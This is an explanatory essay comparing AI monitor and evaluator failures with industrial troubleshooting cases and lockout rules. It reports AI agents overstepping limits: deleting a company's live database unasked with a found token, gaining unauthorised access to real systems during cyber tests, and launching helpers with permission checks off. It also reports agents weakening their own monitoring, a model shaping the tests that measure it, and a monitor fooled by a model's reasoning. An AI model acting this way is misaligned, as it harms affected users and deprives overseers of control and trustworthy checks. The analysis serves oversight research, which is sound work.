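One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user must follow a multi-step plan as it unfolds. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. The reply is that these help, but tired users may not read them closely, and an explanation can make a wrong action look trustworthy.

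These arguments are reasonable, but the paper is a position paper with no new measurements. Some of its evidence is users' own reports that they struggle to stay attentive, and some comes from other tasks, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, because neither kind of evidence shows that people catch fewer harmful actions after months of overseeing agents.

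Mitchell and colleagues propose a method that could test the central claim. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output and record how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught fewer at the end of a long day but recovered by the next morning, fatigue would be the likely cause. If they kept getting worse over several months, even when rested, that would suggest a loss of skill or a lasting habit of inattention.

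Writing mainly about British financial firms in *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that when organisations name human oversight as their backup for AI, "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control." People must be available to do the work, still know how to do it without AI, and do it often enough to stay capable. For example, a bank whose AI assistant answers customers' questions can fall back on its call centre only if it still employs enough people there. Managers may be tempted to cut those jobs because the assistant works well, and the written plan could still list the call centre as the fallback after the staff had gone.

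Shelby offers no data on how many firms have a fallback that exists only on paper, but the principle hardly needs data, since people who are absent or have forgotten the work cannot take it over. The San Francisco power cut shows that Shelby's conditions should also cover load. Waymo's assistants were on duty and answered requests every day, yet they could not keep up when so many requests arrived at once. Likewise, a bank's call centre might cope with the few customers whom its automated assistant cannot help, but be overwhelmed when the assistant stops working for all of them.

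## What has gone wrong while software and AI systems were being repaired?

Engineers often repair software while customers are still using it, so a wrong command can do damage immediately. In two well-documented cases that did not involve AI, one repair deepened a trading firm's losses and another deleted a company's live data. In 2026 an AI agent deleted a database while trying to fix a login problem. AI companies have also disclosed repairs that affected an evaluator or a monitor, with no known harm.

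### Knight Capital: a fix that spread the fault

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router sent out millions of unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

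The trouble began with a software update for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The new code reused a flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and they never tested the function again. In late July 2012 a technician installing the new code missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

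When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept trading without counting the shares it had already bought or sold. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that collected unmatched trades. Because several systems fed that account, they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market.

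In one attempt to fix the problem, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. The new code had kept those servers from running the old function, Power Peg, so removing it let flagged orders activate Power Peg there too. Undoing a recent update is often sensible, because the system presumably worked the day before, but here the repair triggered the harmful behavior, much as freeing a stuck part can start a press.

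In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million on the shares it had bought and sold by mistake. The trades also moved prices, which left some other investors worse off and others better off. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

The SEC found that uninstalling the code made the problem worse but did not estimate by how much. Part of the $460 million would have been lost anyway, because the eighth server was already trading when the team intervened.

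Better safeguards could have limited the damage whatever the team did. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account for unmatched trades had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the trading when the total passed it. The main risk screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The team also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, though the SEC considered such guidance necessary for a firm with direct market access.

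Knight had also missed warnings. Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight had also failed to return a system to service properly in an earlier incident. After a weekend disaster recovery test in October 2011, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then added a check for test data and changed the system involved, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

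### GitLab: a repair on the wrong machine

Knight was losing money before anyone tried to fix the router. GitLab, a company that hosts programmers' code and their discussions about it, had a working main database until an engineer deleted much of it during a repair, according to the company's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017).

GitLab's website ran on a primary database, and a secondary one kept a continuously updated copy in case the primary failed. On 31 January 2017 the primary was under unusually heavy load. Some of the load probably came from spam, and some came from a job deleting a GitLab employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse. By about 23:00 UTC the secondary had fallen so far behind that the primary had discarded records of changes the secondary still needed, and the copying stopped.

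To restart it, the engineers had to empty the secondary's data folder and copy everything across again. The copying tool hung without a useful message. They changed some settings and restarted the primary, but the tool still hung. At about 23:30 an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left files in the secondary's folder and decided to empty it again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The two machines' names differed by a single digit. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing the mistake, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

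The tool was working normally. It waits silently until the primary starts sending data, as a colleague who was not there that evening later explained, but GitLab's written instructions did not make this clear. The deletion would therefore probably not have helped even on the right machine.

GitLab then found that most of its backups were useless. The engineers had already wiped the secondary database as part of the repair. The daily backup program had been failing because it was too old for the database version in use, and the receiving mail system had rejected the emails reporting those failures. GitLab had not switched on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed that its other backups were sufficient, much as people at Buncefield had neglected one protection because they relied on another. Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing whether the backups could be restored.

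GitLab recovered using a copy of its database that an engineer had made about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data. The copy was on slow disks, so the site was down for about 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost roughly six hours of database changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately from the database.

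Afterwards GitLab planned to make the command prompt show more clearly which machine an engineer was using. It put more effort into recovery, with hourly snapshots, automatic backup tests and a named owner for data safety. It reasoned that a safer delete command would prevent only one kind of accident, whereas a working backup also helps after a disk fault or an unforeseen mistake.

### PocketOS: an AI agent as the troubleshooter

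People made the repairs at Knight and GitLab. At PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles, an AI agent tried to fix a fault.

PocketOS kept its database with a hosting company called Railway. PocketOS's programmers used Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch (roughly, its login details were not the ones the system expected). The agent tried to solve this by deleting the Railway storage volume that held the live database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

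To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's system accepted the request without requiring confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
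|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the volume. Crane contacts Railway's chief executive within ten minutes |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental firms have no record of recent bookings. PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup, and Crane publishes his account |
| Sunday 26 April | Railway recovers the data |
| By Friday 1 May | Railway has made the same kind of deletion reversible for 48 hours |

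On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that could no longer see their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he wrote his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, so his post describes a loss that looked permanent. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane on the Sunday. The deletion therefore caused about two days of disruption and a lot of manual work.

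Most of the account of what the agent did and why comes from Crane, an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers. Railway, which has its own interests, confirms the central facts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume, and that nobody could undo a deletion made that way.

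The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, writes that they were stored on the same volume and disappeared with it. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The full recovery shows that a copy survived, but PocketOS could not reach it without help, so the copy was of little use to the company over the weekend.

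Crane also complained that every Railway token gave complete control. Abdelwahab said that Railway did offer tokens with narrower permissions, but that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS had stored a far more powerful token than it needed.

Crane's post is best known for the agent's "confession". Asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken a rule against destructive actions nobody had requested. This is weak evidence of why it deleted the volume, because a language model can write a plausible but incorrect explanation of an earlier action. Crane confirms that the project's instructions contained safety rules, which evidently did not stop the command. He also quotes Cursor's advertising about its guardrails against destructive commands, but does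 not say whether PocketOS had switched them on.

This was only partly an AI failure. A person had also deleted the wrong database at GitLab, and Railway's system would have carried out the same deletion just as quickly for a careless engineer with the same token. A short delay before permanent deletion would probably have prevented the loss, since Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes. Railway's dashboard already had such a delay, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions requested by software would have one too.

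The agent added to the danger by deciding that deletion was a reasonable repair, looking for the means to carry it out and acting before anyone could review the idea. Anthropic had seen related behaviour before it released the model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, notes that the model sometimes took risky actions without first asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the release, *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes a passage from the card that mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal use. The same passage describes the model as less likely than earlier ones to take directly destructive actions, so the PocketOS deletion was not typical of its behaviour in testing.

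### A model that helped to repair its own tests

Anthropic also disclosed in the card that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the software that was evaluating the model, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic did not describe the individual faults or the model's changes. It warned that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities."

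An ordinary mistake could also distort the result. Suppose a test of a dangerous ability has 100 tasks, and 20 of them crash because of a software fault. The model solves 60 of the other 80, or 75%. If a hurried fix counts every crash as a failure, the score drops to 60%. If the danger threshold is 70%, the model would then appear safe. Because the software would run without errors, staff might not check how it had treated the crashes. Anthropic acknowledged a similar danger when it wrote that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

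The company said the risk was not significant this time because models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Claude Opus 4.6.

The second reason is partly circular, because some of that evidence may have come from test software that the model helped to repair. Mowshowitz raises a related doubt. Anthropic had found that, when told to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, the model was significantly better at it than its predecessors. Anthropic did not think this undermined its other conclusions, but Mowshowitz asks about such behaviours, "if they were indeed invalidating the tests, would we know?"

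Anthropic also had evidence from the model's behavior in real use and from outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute. The automated tests did not settle the important question of whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Its scores had roughly reached the level below which Anthropic could easily have ruled this out, so the company relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. A faulty test that made the model look weak would therefore have had less influence on that decision.

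Critics objected to the survey too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the process to Anthropic marking its own homework and pointed to the social pressure on employees, though he did not expect the model to be dangerous. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, praised Anthropic for disclosing so much but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight." He called for independent evaluators with real authority and complained that the company's outside testers had too little time for meaningful tests.

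Mowshowitz thought the release would probably have been fine after proper testing, but he no longer trusted the procedure to reveal a reason to hold back a more capable model. This is the most persuasive of these objections because it holds even if nothing went wrong with Claude Opus 4.6. If a company comes to rely on a repair method while the stakes are low, it may find the method hard to give up when models are more capable and release schedules are just as tight. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests, so its first reason is a weaker guide to later models.

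Other developers work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* presents it as an achievement that the team used early versions of the model to debug its own training and diagnose its test results.

These arrangements lack a check by a person or system that does not depend on the model under test. An internal team at Anthropic critiqued the report on the model's capabilities, but a reviewer who sees only the finished report may not notice a faulty repair to the software behind it. No harm is known to have followed, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a mistaken finding that a model is safe can look the same as a correct one.

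Repairs can also affect monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened safety alerts while working on a repair, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), which reports no resulting harm. No reliable barrier separated the agent from its own monitoring, and OpenAI said it was working to make such changes harder. A person reviewing a repair like this should therefore check the monitoring as well as the part the agent was supposed to fix.

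### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Three of these five cases caused clear harm, but the five are not a representative sample of software repairs, because each became public for a particular reason. A regulator investigated Knight after its mistaken trades disrupted the market. GitLab chose to be unusually open and even streamed its recovery on YouTube. Crane wanted to warn other customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI published their cases themselves. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a framework for such disclosures in September 2026, but outsiders still see mainly what a company decides to release. Hardly anyone writes about the many repairs that engineers and agents complete without trouble.

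The cases are also only indirect evidence about how well a person would watch an agent after an AI monitor stopped working, because none of them involved people filling in for such a monitor. They do show that a repair can cause damage or weaken a safeguard.

Figures from OpenAI give an idea of how many agent runs lie behind the few known incidents. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding runs by agents over about five months. Around 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered the highest level. If each conversation corresponds to one run, that is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs.

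Those figures do not separate repairs from other work, so they cannot show whether repairs are riskier. They also include only what the monitor flagged. An agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake while trying to fix a fault might not look misaligned, and the monitor could also miss some of the behaviour it was built to catch.

A company with such records could still make the comparison that factories mostly lack. It would have to label each run as a repair or as other work, count harmful outcomes as well as alerts, and compare tasks with similar access. Access matters because an agent repairing a live database can do more damage than one drafting a test, even if it makes no more mistakes.

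## Does the comparison between machines and AI oversight hold?

The comparison holds in part. As in a factory, an AI monitor can fail, and harm can occur while people take over from it. But a jam brings a person close to a machine they normally stay away from, whereas an AI agent is in contact with the things it could damage whenever it works. In that respect, a monitor outage is more like a railway losing its signals than a jam in a robot cell. Both comparisons are much weaker if nobody notices that the safeguard has failed, and some AI safeguards have been missing for months unnoticed.

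### The three conditions, applied to an agent

Backström's three conditions for a machine injury have close equivalents for an AI agent: something valuable is within its reach, it takes a harmful action, and no check blocks that action.

People come into contact with a fenced robot when they enter its cell to troubleshoot it, but an AI agent has to interact with people to do its job. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a version of Claude that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. It lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. None of this required any part of the system to break, because the agent's ordinary work was to buy and sell things.

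Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did more than it should have, for example by submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but they show that agents can reach external systems during testing and office work.

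When a blocking monitor goes down and the software continues running, the agent keeps the same access, but the monitor no longer checks its actions.

| | Jammed robot cell | Railway without signals | AI agent without its monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can come to harm | Mainly the person clearing the jam | Passengers and crew | Data, money, computer systems and the people who depend on them |
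| Contact in normal running | Little, because a fence keeps people out | Constant, because trains share the track | Constant, because the work requires access |
| What the failure changes | A person goes to the hazard | Nothing keeps the trains apart | Nothing checks the agent's actions |
| Who bears a troubleshooter's mistake | Mostly the troubleshooter | Mostly other people | Mostly other people |
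| Effect of stopping | Safe only once the energy is gone | Prevents collisions but strands passengers | Prevents new actions but does not undo earlier ones |

### How far the railway comparison goes

When signals fail, somebody has to authorise each train manually, as the Shanghai dispatchers did by telephone. A user who approves an agent's commands while the monitor is down has much the same job.

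The agent's user has a harder task than the dispatcher, though, who mainly needs to know whether the track ahead is clear and can ask the station at the other end. The user may have to work out what a command would do to a system they have never seen.

Signals also apply to every train, while many AI monitors read only a sample of the traffic. The security blog ai.rud.is lists the rates for Anthropic's internal use in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its summary of the company's report. One monitor reads 25% of the consequential commands from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other traffic in which a model uses tools. Losing that monitor for an hour would make little difference to the oversight of that other traffic, because it would have read only one item in 500.

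That monitor also works from records, after the agent has acted. If it fails for an hour, staff can later run it on the records from that hour and find any harm, though somewhat late. The railway comparison therefore fits a monitor that blocks actions, such as Claude Code's auto mode, better than one that reviews them afterwards.

### Hours for monitors, decisions for evaluators

The danger of a monitor outage grows with its length. Suppose that agents take *n* actions an hour and that a share *q* of these would do harm. The working monitor blocks a share *m* of the harmful actions, and the people who stand in for it block a share *f*. An outage of *T* hours then lets through this many extra harmful actions:

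extra harmful actions = *T* × *n* × *q* × (*m* − *f*)

In an invented example, agents take 10,000 actions an hour, and one in 100,000 is harmful. A monitor blocks 80% of the harmful actions, and people block 30% when the monitor is down. An outage then lets through an extra 0.05 harmful actions an hour, or one every 20 hours. Pausing the agents reduces *n* to zero. Manual approval also lowers *n*, because agents have to wait for an answer, so a short outage with careful approval might be safer than normal operation.

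The harm from a faulty evaluator depends more on which decisions use its results than on how long it is broken. A test of dangerous abilities can be broken for a month without consequence if nobody uses its results, but if it is broken on the afternoon when it produces the score for a release, the mistake may last as long as the model is in use. A vehicle inspection that passes a car with bad brakes is therefore a better comparison than railway signalling.

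Something similar happened with a written risk assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. The filters that block help with biological weapons were not running there. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", so the mistaken rating had stood for about six months.

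An evaluator can also stop being useful without any fault in its software. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic admitting that its most concrete task-based tests no longer detect improvements in its models' abilities. Axios adds that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A developer that knows its tests are inconclusive can at least allow for that, which it would have no reason to do if it trusted a wrong score.

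The distinction between hours and decisions does not hold when the evaluation involves running a capable agent. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

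The incidents involved seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. These evaluators therefore created risk with each hour of testing, before anyone used their scores to make a decision.

These cases also resemble the robot cell more than the railway. Like the fence around a robot cell, a sealed test environment is supposed to prevent contact with the outside, and here the fault created that contact. The comparison differs in one respect, because the agents got out through the gap, while in a factory a person goes in.

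### What makes AI easier

Pausing agents often causes little disruption. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it also paused the riskier parts of its models' training for several weeks. Nobody had to approach a live machine to do this, and a paused program has no trapped air pressure or raised load. However, Anthropic was pausing its own tests and training. A customer whose agents run part of a business might find a pause far more disruptive.

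Software also leaves far better records than factories do. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three of the incidents. It reports that it later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

A factory cannot rerun an accident with a different fence, but Anthropic could run other monitors over the records of three of these incidents:

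- Auto mode would have denied 66% of the model's actions in one incident, 55% in another and only 7% in the third. Anthropic thinks the third looked so much like a normal exercise that the monitor's instructions told it to allow the activity.
- A monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the most serious incident, in which it flagged about 1% of the actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. With the model's written reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.
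- New monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic built them in response to these incidents, so this is a weak test of how they would handle a different one.

These results suggest that *m* in the formula above varies greatly from case to case. If a monitor would have missed the harmful action anyway, its outage adds no risk.

Records are useful only if they exist and somebody searches the right ones. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts, including those of the fourth incident. The site ai.rud.is describes another case, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by the automated monitoring. The agent started helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People found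 out from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

### What makes AI harder

The same records are far too long for people to read in full. One person working full time would need about 400 years to read 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each. The monitoring of Anthropic's internal use passes about 50 cases a week to researchers, according to ai.rud.is. People who try to replace a failed monitor can therefore check only a tiny share of what it checked, unless the agents slow down.

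Human judgment is not always better on the cases people do read. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Some actions cannot be undone. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, a model put harmful software on a public site for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Pausing the model after that would not have helped the owners of those systems. Shelby points out that an autonomous system's errors spread at machine speed, before a person can intervene. A train dispatcher also has little time to correct a mistake, but one wrong instruction seldom misdirects as many as 15 trains.

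AI increasingly does the checking and repairs too, as when Claude Opus 4.6 helped debug its own tests. Anthropic had little choice but to use Claude to search millions of Claude's transcripts, but a weakness the models share could affect both the behaviour in those transcripts and the search for it. An AI system might also act differently if it could tell that nobody was watching.

### When nobody knows

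In the cases discussed so far, somebody knew about the failure. If nobody knows, nobody pauses the agents or takes over from the monitor, and the exposure to risk occurs during what looks like normal operation. This is the best argument against treating AI oversight as a troubleshooting problem at all.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests support the comparison. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. The first incidents affected three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

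Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most, the only check was software reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The missing biological weapons filters went unnoticed for longer. According to The Next Web, a setting intended only for internal use switched them off on the contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. It also switched off the log of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

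Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that other similar gaps were more likely to exist than it had thought.

In both cases the protection was missing from the start, so no working safeguard broke down. Shelby describes how a working safeguard can fail gradually, which he calls silent degradation. In his hypothetical example, a bank's credit-scoring model starts receiving applications from a new type of customer. The model still processes every application on time, and the bank's availability monitoring shows no problem, but the model's decisions get steadily worse. An AI monitor could plausibly decline in the same way when developers replace the agent it monitors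 with a newer one.

Staff might not recognise the decline even if they tracked the monitor's output. If it used to flag one action in 1,000 and now flags one in 5,000, the agents may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more misbehaviour. Shelby recommends checking whether a system's inputs have changed and whether its outputs are still accurate, and deciding in advance how inaccurate they must be to count as a failure.

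A second monitor that works differently can also reveal what the first one misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after responding. The researchers report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, even though those methods had presumably been running normally.

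In a comparison using the Claude Fable 5 model, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. Because the comparison relied on the classifier's labels, it could not reveal harm that both methods missed.

The calculation changes considerably when a failure goes unnoticed. Eleven months is about 8,000 hours, as long as 2,000 four-hour outages, and *f* is zero because nobody is standing in. Harm does not depend on length alone, since the filters' absence apparently caused no harm while the much shorter test runs affected real organisations. But these cases suggest that undetected gaps may expose people to AI systems for far longer than the outages that staff know about.

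The troubleshooting comparison is therefore limited but still relevant. At Balasore, and probably at Buncefield, a silent failure began with work on a safeguard, and AI safeguards are also repaired and reconfigured. The railway comparison still holds too, since Balasore's wrong green signal corresponds to a silent failure.

### The missing figures

To find out whether monitor outages are dangerous, a company would need to record how many hours its monitor was down and how many harmful incidents occurred while it was working and while it was down. It could then compare the hourly incident rates, as in the factory calculation.

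Suppose a monitor is down for 10 hours out of 1,000, and two of 20 incidents happen during those 10 hours. The incident rate is then 11 times as high during the outage as at other times. If only one of the 20 had happened during the outage, the ratio would be about five. With so few incidents, a company would need years of records, or would have to pool its records with other companies', to estimate the ratio reliably.

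Anthropic's disclosures do not supply these figures. The sampling rates describe how much the monitors cover when they work, but not their downtime. Six of the first 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, led to the three original incidents. That rate is for tests without the usual safeguards, and there is no matching rate for tests that had them. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell what the rate applies to.

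Even with good records, comparing incidents when the monitor is on and off could be misleading. Monitors may fail most often under heavy load, when agents are also taking the most actions, so a fair comparison would count incidents per action as well as per hour. A more serious problem is that the monitor itself often detects the incidents, so fewer come to light during an outage, and the outage looks safer than it was. To correct for this, staff would have to search the records of both periods afterwards in the same way.

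They would also need to know how well the monitor works when it is running, which is hard to measure because harmful actions are rare. Jarmak gives an example in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would cut the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. Testers can include more defective items, but then have to adjust the results to reflect how rare defects are in real use.

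Different records would be useful for evaluators. A developer would have to record which release decisions relied on each test, which tests later proved faulty, and how long each decision stood before anyone corrected it.

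## Should the system be stopped while its safeguard is repaired?

Stopping is usually the safer choice if the system can stop without causing harm and the repair does not need it running. Factories have a detailed procedure for this, called lockout, and much of it also applies to AI agents. Lockout is less useful where a service has to continue. Many factory workers also skip it, even though US law requires it.

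### Lockout, step by step

The American rule is OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), which took effect in January 1990. It protects people who service a machine from an unexpected start or a release of stored energy. The full text, in eCFR's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out these steps in a fixed order:

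1. **Prepare.** The worker finds out what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much of each, and how to control them. The people who operate the machine must also know that it is about to stop.
2. **Shut down.** The worker stops the machine in an orderly way, because an abrupt stop can create new hazards.
3. **Isolate.** The worker physically cuts off the energy with a device such as a circuit breaker or a valve. Push buttons and selector switches do not count.
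4. **Lock.** Each worker puts a personal lock on that device, and normally only the same worker may remove it.
5. **Release stored energy.** The worker drains air pressure, discharges capacitors and lowers or blocks raised parts. If energy could build up again, the checks continue until the job is done.
6. **Verify.** After making sure that nobody is exposed, the worker tries to start the machine, then returns the controls to "off".

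These steps would probably have saved the man who died under the palletiser in Quebec, because with the power isolated, the lever he pushed could not have brought the gripper down. The gripper could still have fallen under its own weight, which is why the fifth step includes blocking raised parts.

If a device cannot be locked, the employer may use a warning tag, but a tag does not hold the device in place. OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags "may evoke a false sense of security."

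### The exception for minor servicing

The rule does not cover normal production, and it covers servicing during production only if a worker has to remove or bypass a guard or put part of the body into a danger zone. Even then, it exempts minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and integral to production, as long as other measures protect the worker effectively.

Many disturbances are borderline cases. OSHA lists unjamming as servicing, so reaching into a machine to free a part normally requires lockout. But if the part sticks ten times a shift, freeing it is repetitive, and the operator would call it routine. An employer could argue that it is also integral to production because the line cannot run without it. An inspector could reply that a machine that jams so often needs repair.

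The exception is therefore most likely to cover the frequent jams that people learn to clear without thinking, so its requirement for other effective protection is the important part. A gate that keeps the machine stopped while it is open might meet that requirement, but a worker's speed and experience would not.

The forklift death in Washington State shows how fine the distinction can be. The employer could have called removing plastic strips routine. The manual required pressing the emergency stop first. That would not have been lockout, because a button is not an isolating device under the rule, but it might have counted as other protection.

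### When the work needs power

Some faults appear only when the machine moves. For tests under power, the rule requires workers to clear away tools, move everyone out of the area, remove the locks, run the test, and then isolate the machine again. This works if workers can watch from a safe distance.

If someone has to stand close to a robot, the main protection is to slow it down. OSHA advises putting the robot in manual mode when someone troubleshoots it inside the fence with the power on, and notes that some of the safeguards used in automatic mode may then be inactive. The current international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218 (February 2025), requires a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

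At that speed, an arm takes two seconds to travel half a metre. At two metres per second it would take a quarter of a second, too little time for most people to react. A slow arm can still crush someone against a post, so the limit helps only a person who can move away or stop the robot. The standard also includes a manual high-speed mode, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. A mode selector that locks in each position keeps a colleague from switching the robot back to automatic.

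The worker can usually stop the robot with a three-position enabling switch, which they hold while the robot moves. The robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position, so either letting go or squeezing harder stops it. In tests, some people let go in an emergency and others tightened their grip, according to an older American robot standard quoted in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*. Under the standard for these switches from the IEC (2020), the international body for electrical standards, holding the switch only allows a separate control to start the machine.

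These functions also have to be reliable. The 2025 robot standard sets a stricter default for reduced speed and the enabling switch than for the emergency stop. KEBA, a controls manufacturer, wrote in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) that one way to comply with the draft was to show fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours, or about one in 260 years of continuous use.

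Remote diagnosis lets people look for faults without going near the robot. NIOSH recommended it after a robot pinned a die-casting operator against a steel pole on 21 July 1984. He had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished a robotics course three weeks earlier. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (NIOSH, 1984) advised fitting instruments that let people do as much troubleshooting as possible from outside the robot's range. It also advised that anyone who still had to enter should have a colleague ready to switch the robot off. But remote instruments only help people find faults, and the operator had apparently gone in to clear scrap metal from the floor, which someone would still have had to do by hand.

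### Does lockout work?

OSHA expected its rule to prevent more than 100 deaths a year. The rate of machinery deaths in American manufacturing barely changed in the 1980s, then fell by 4.59% a year from 1990 to 2001, so the rule may have helped.

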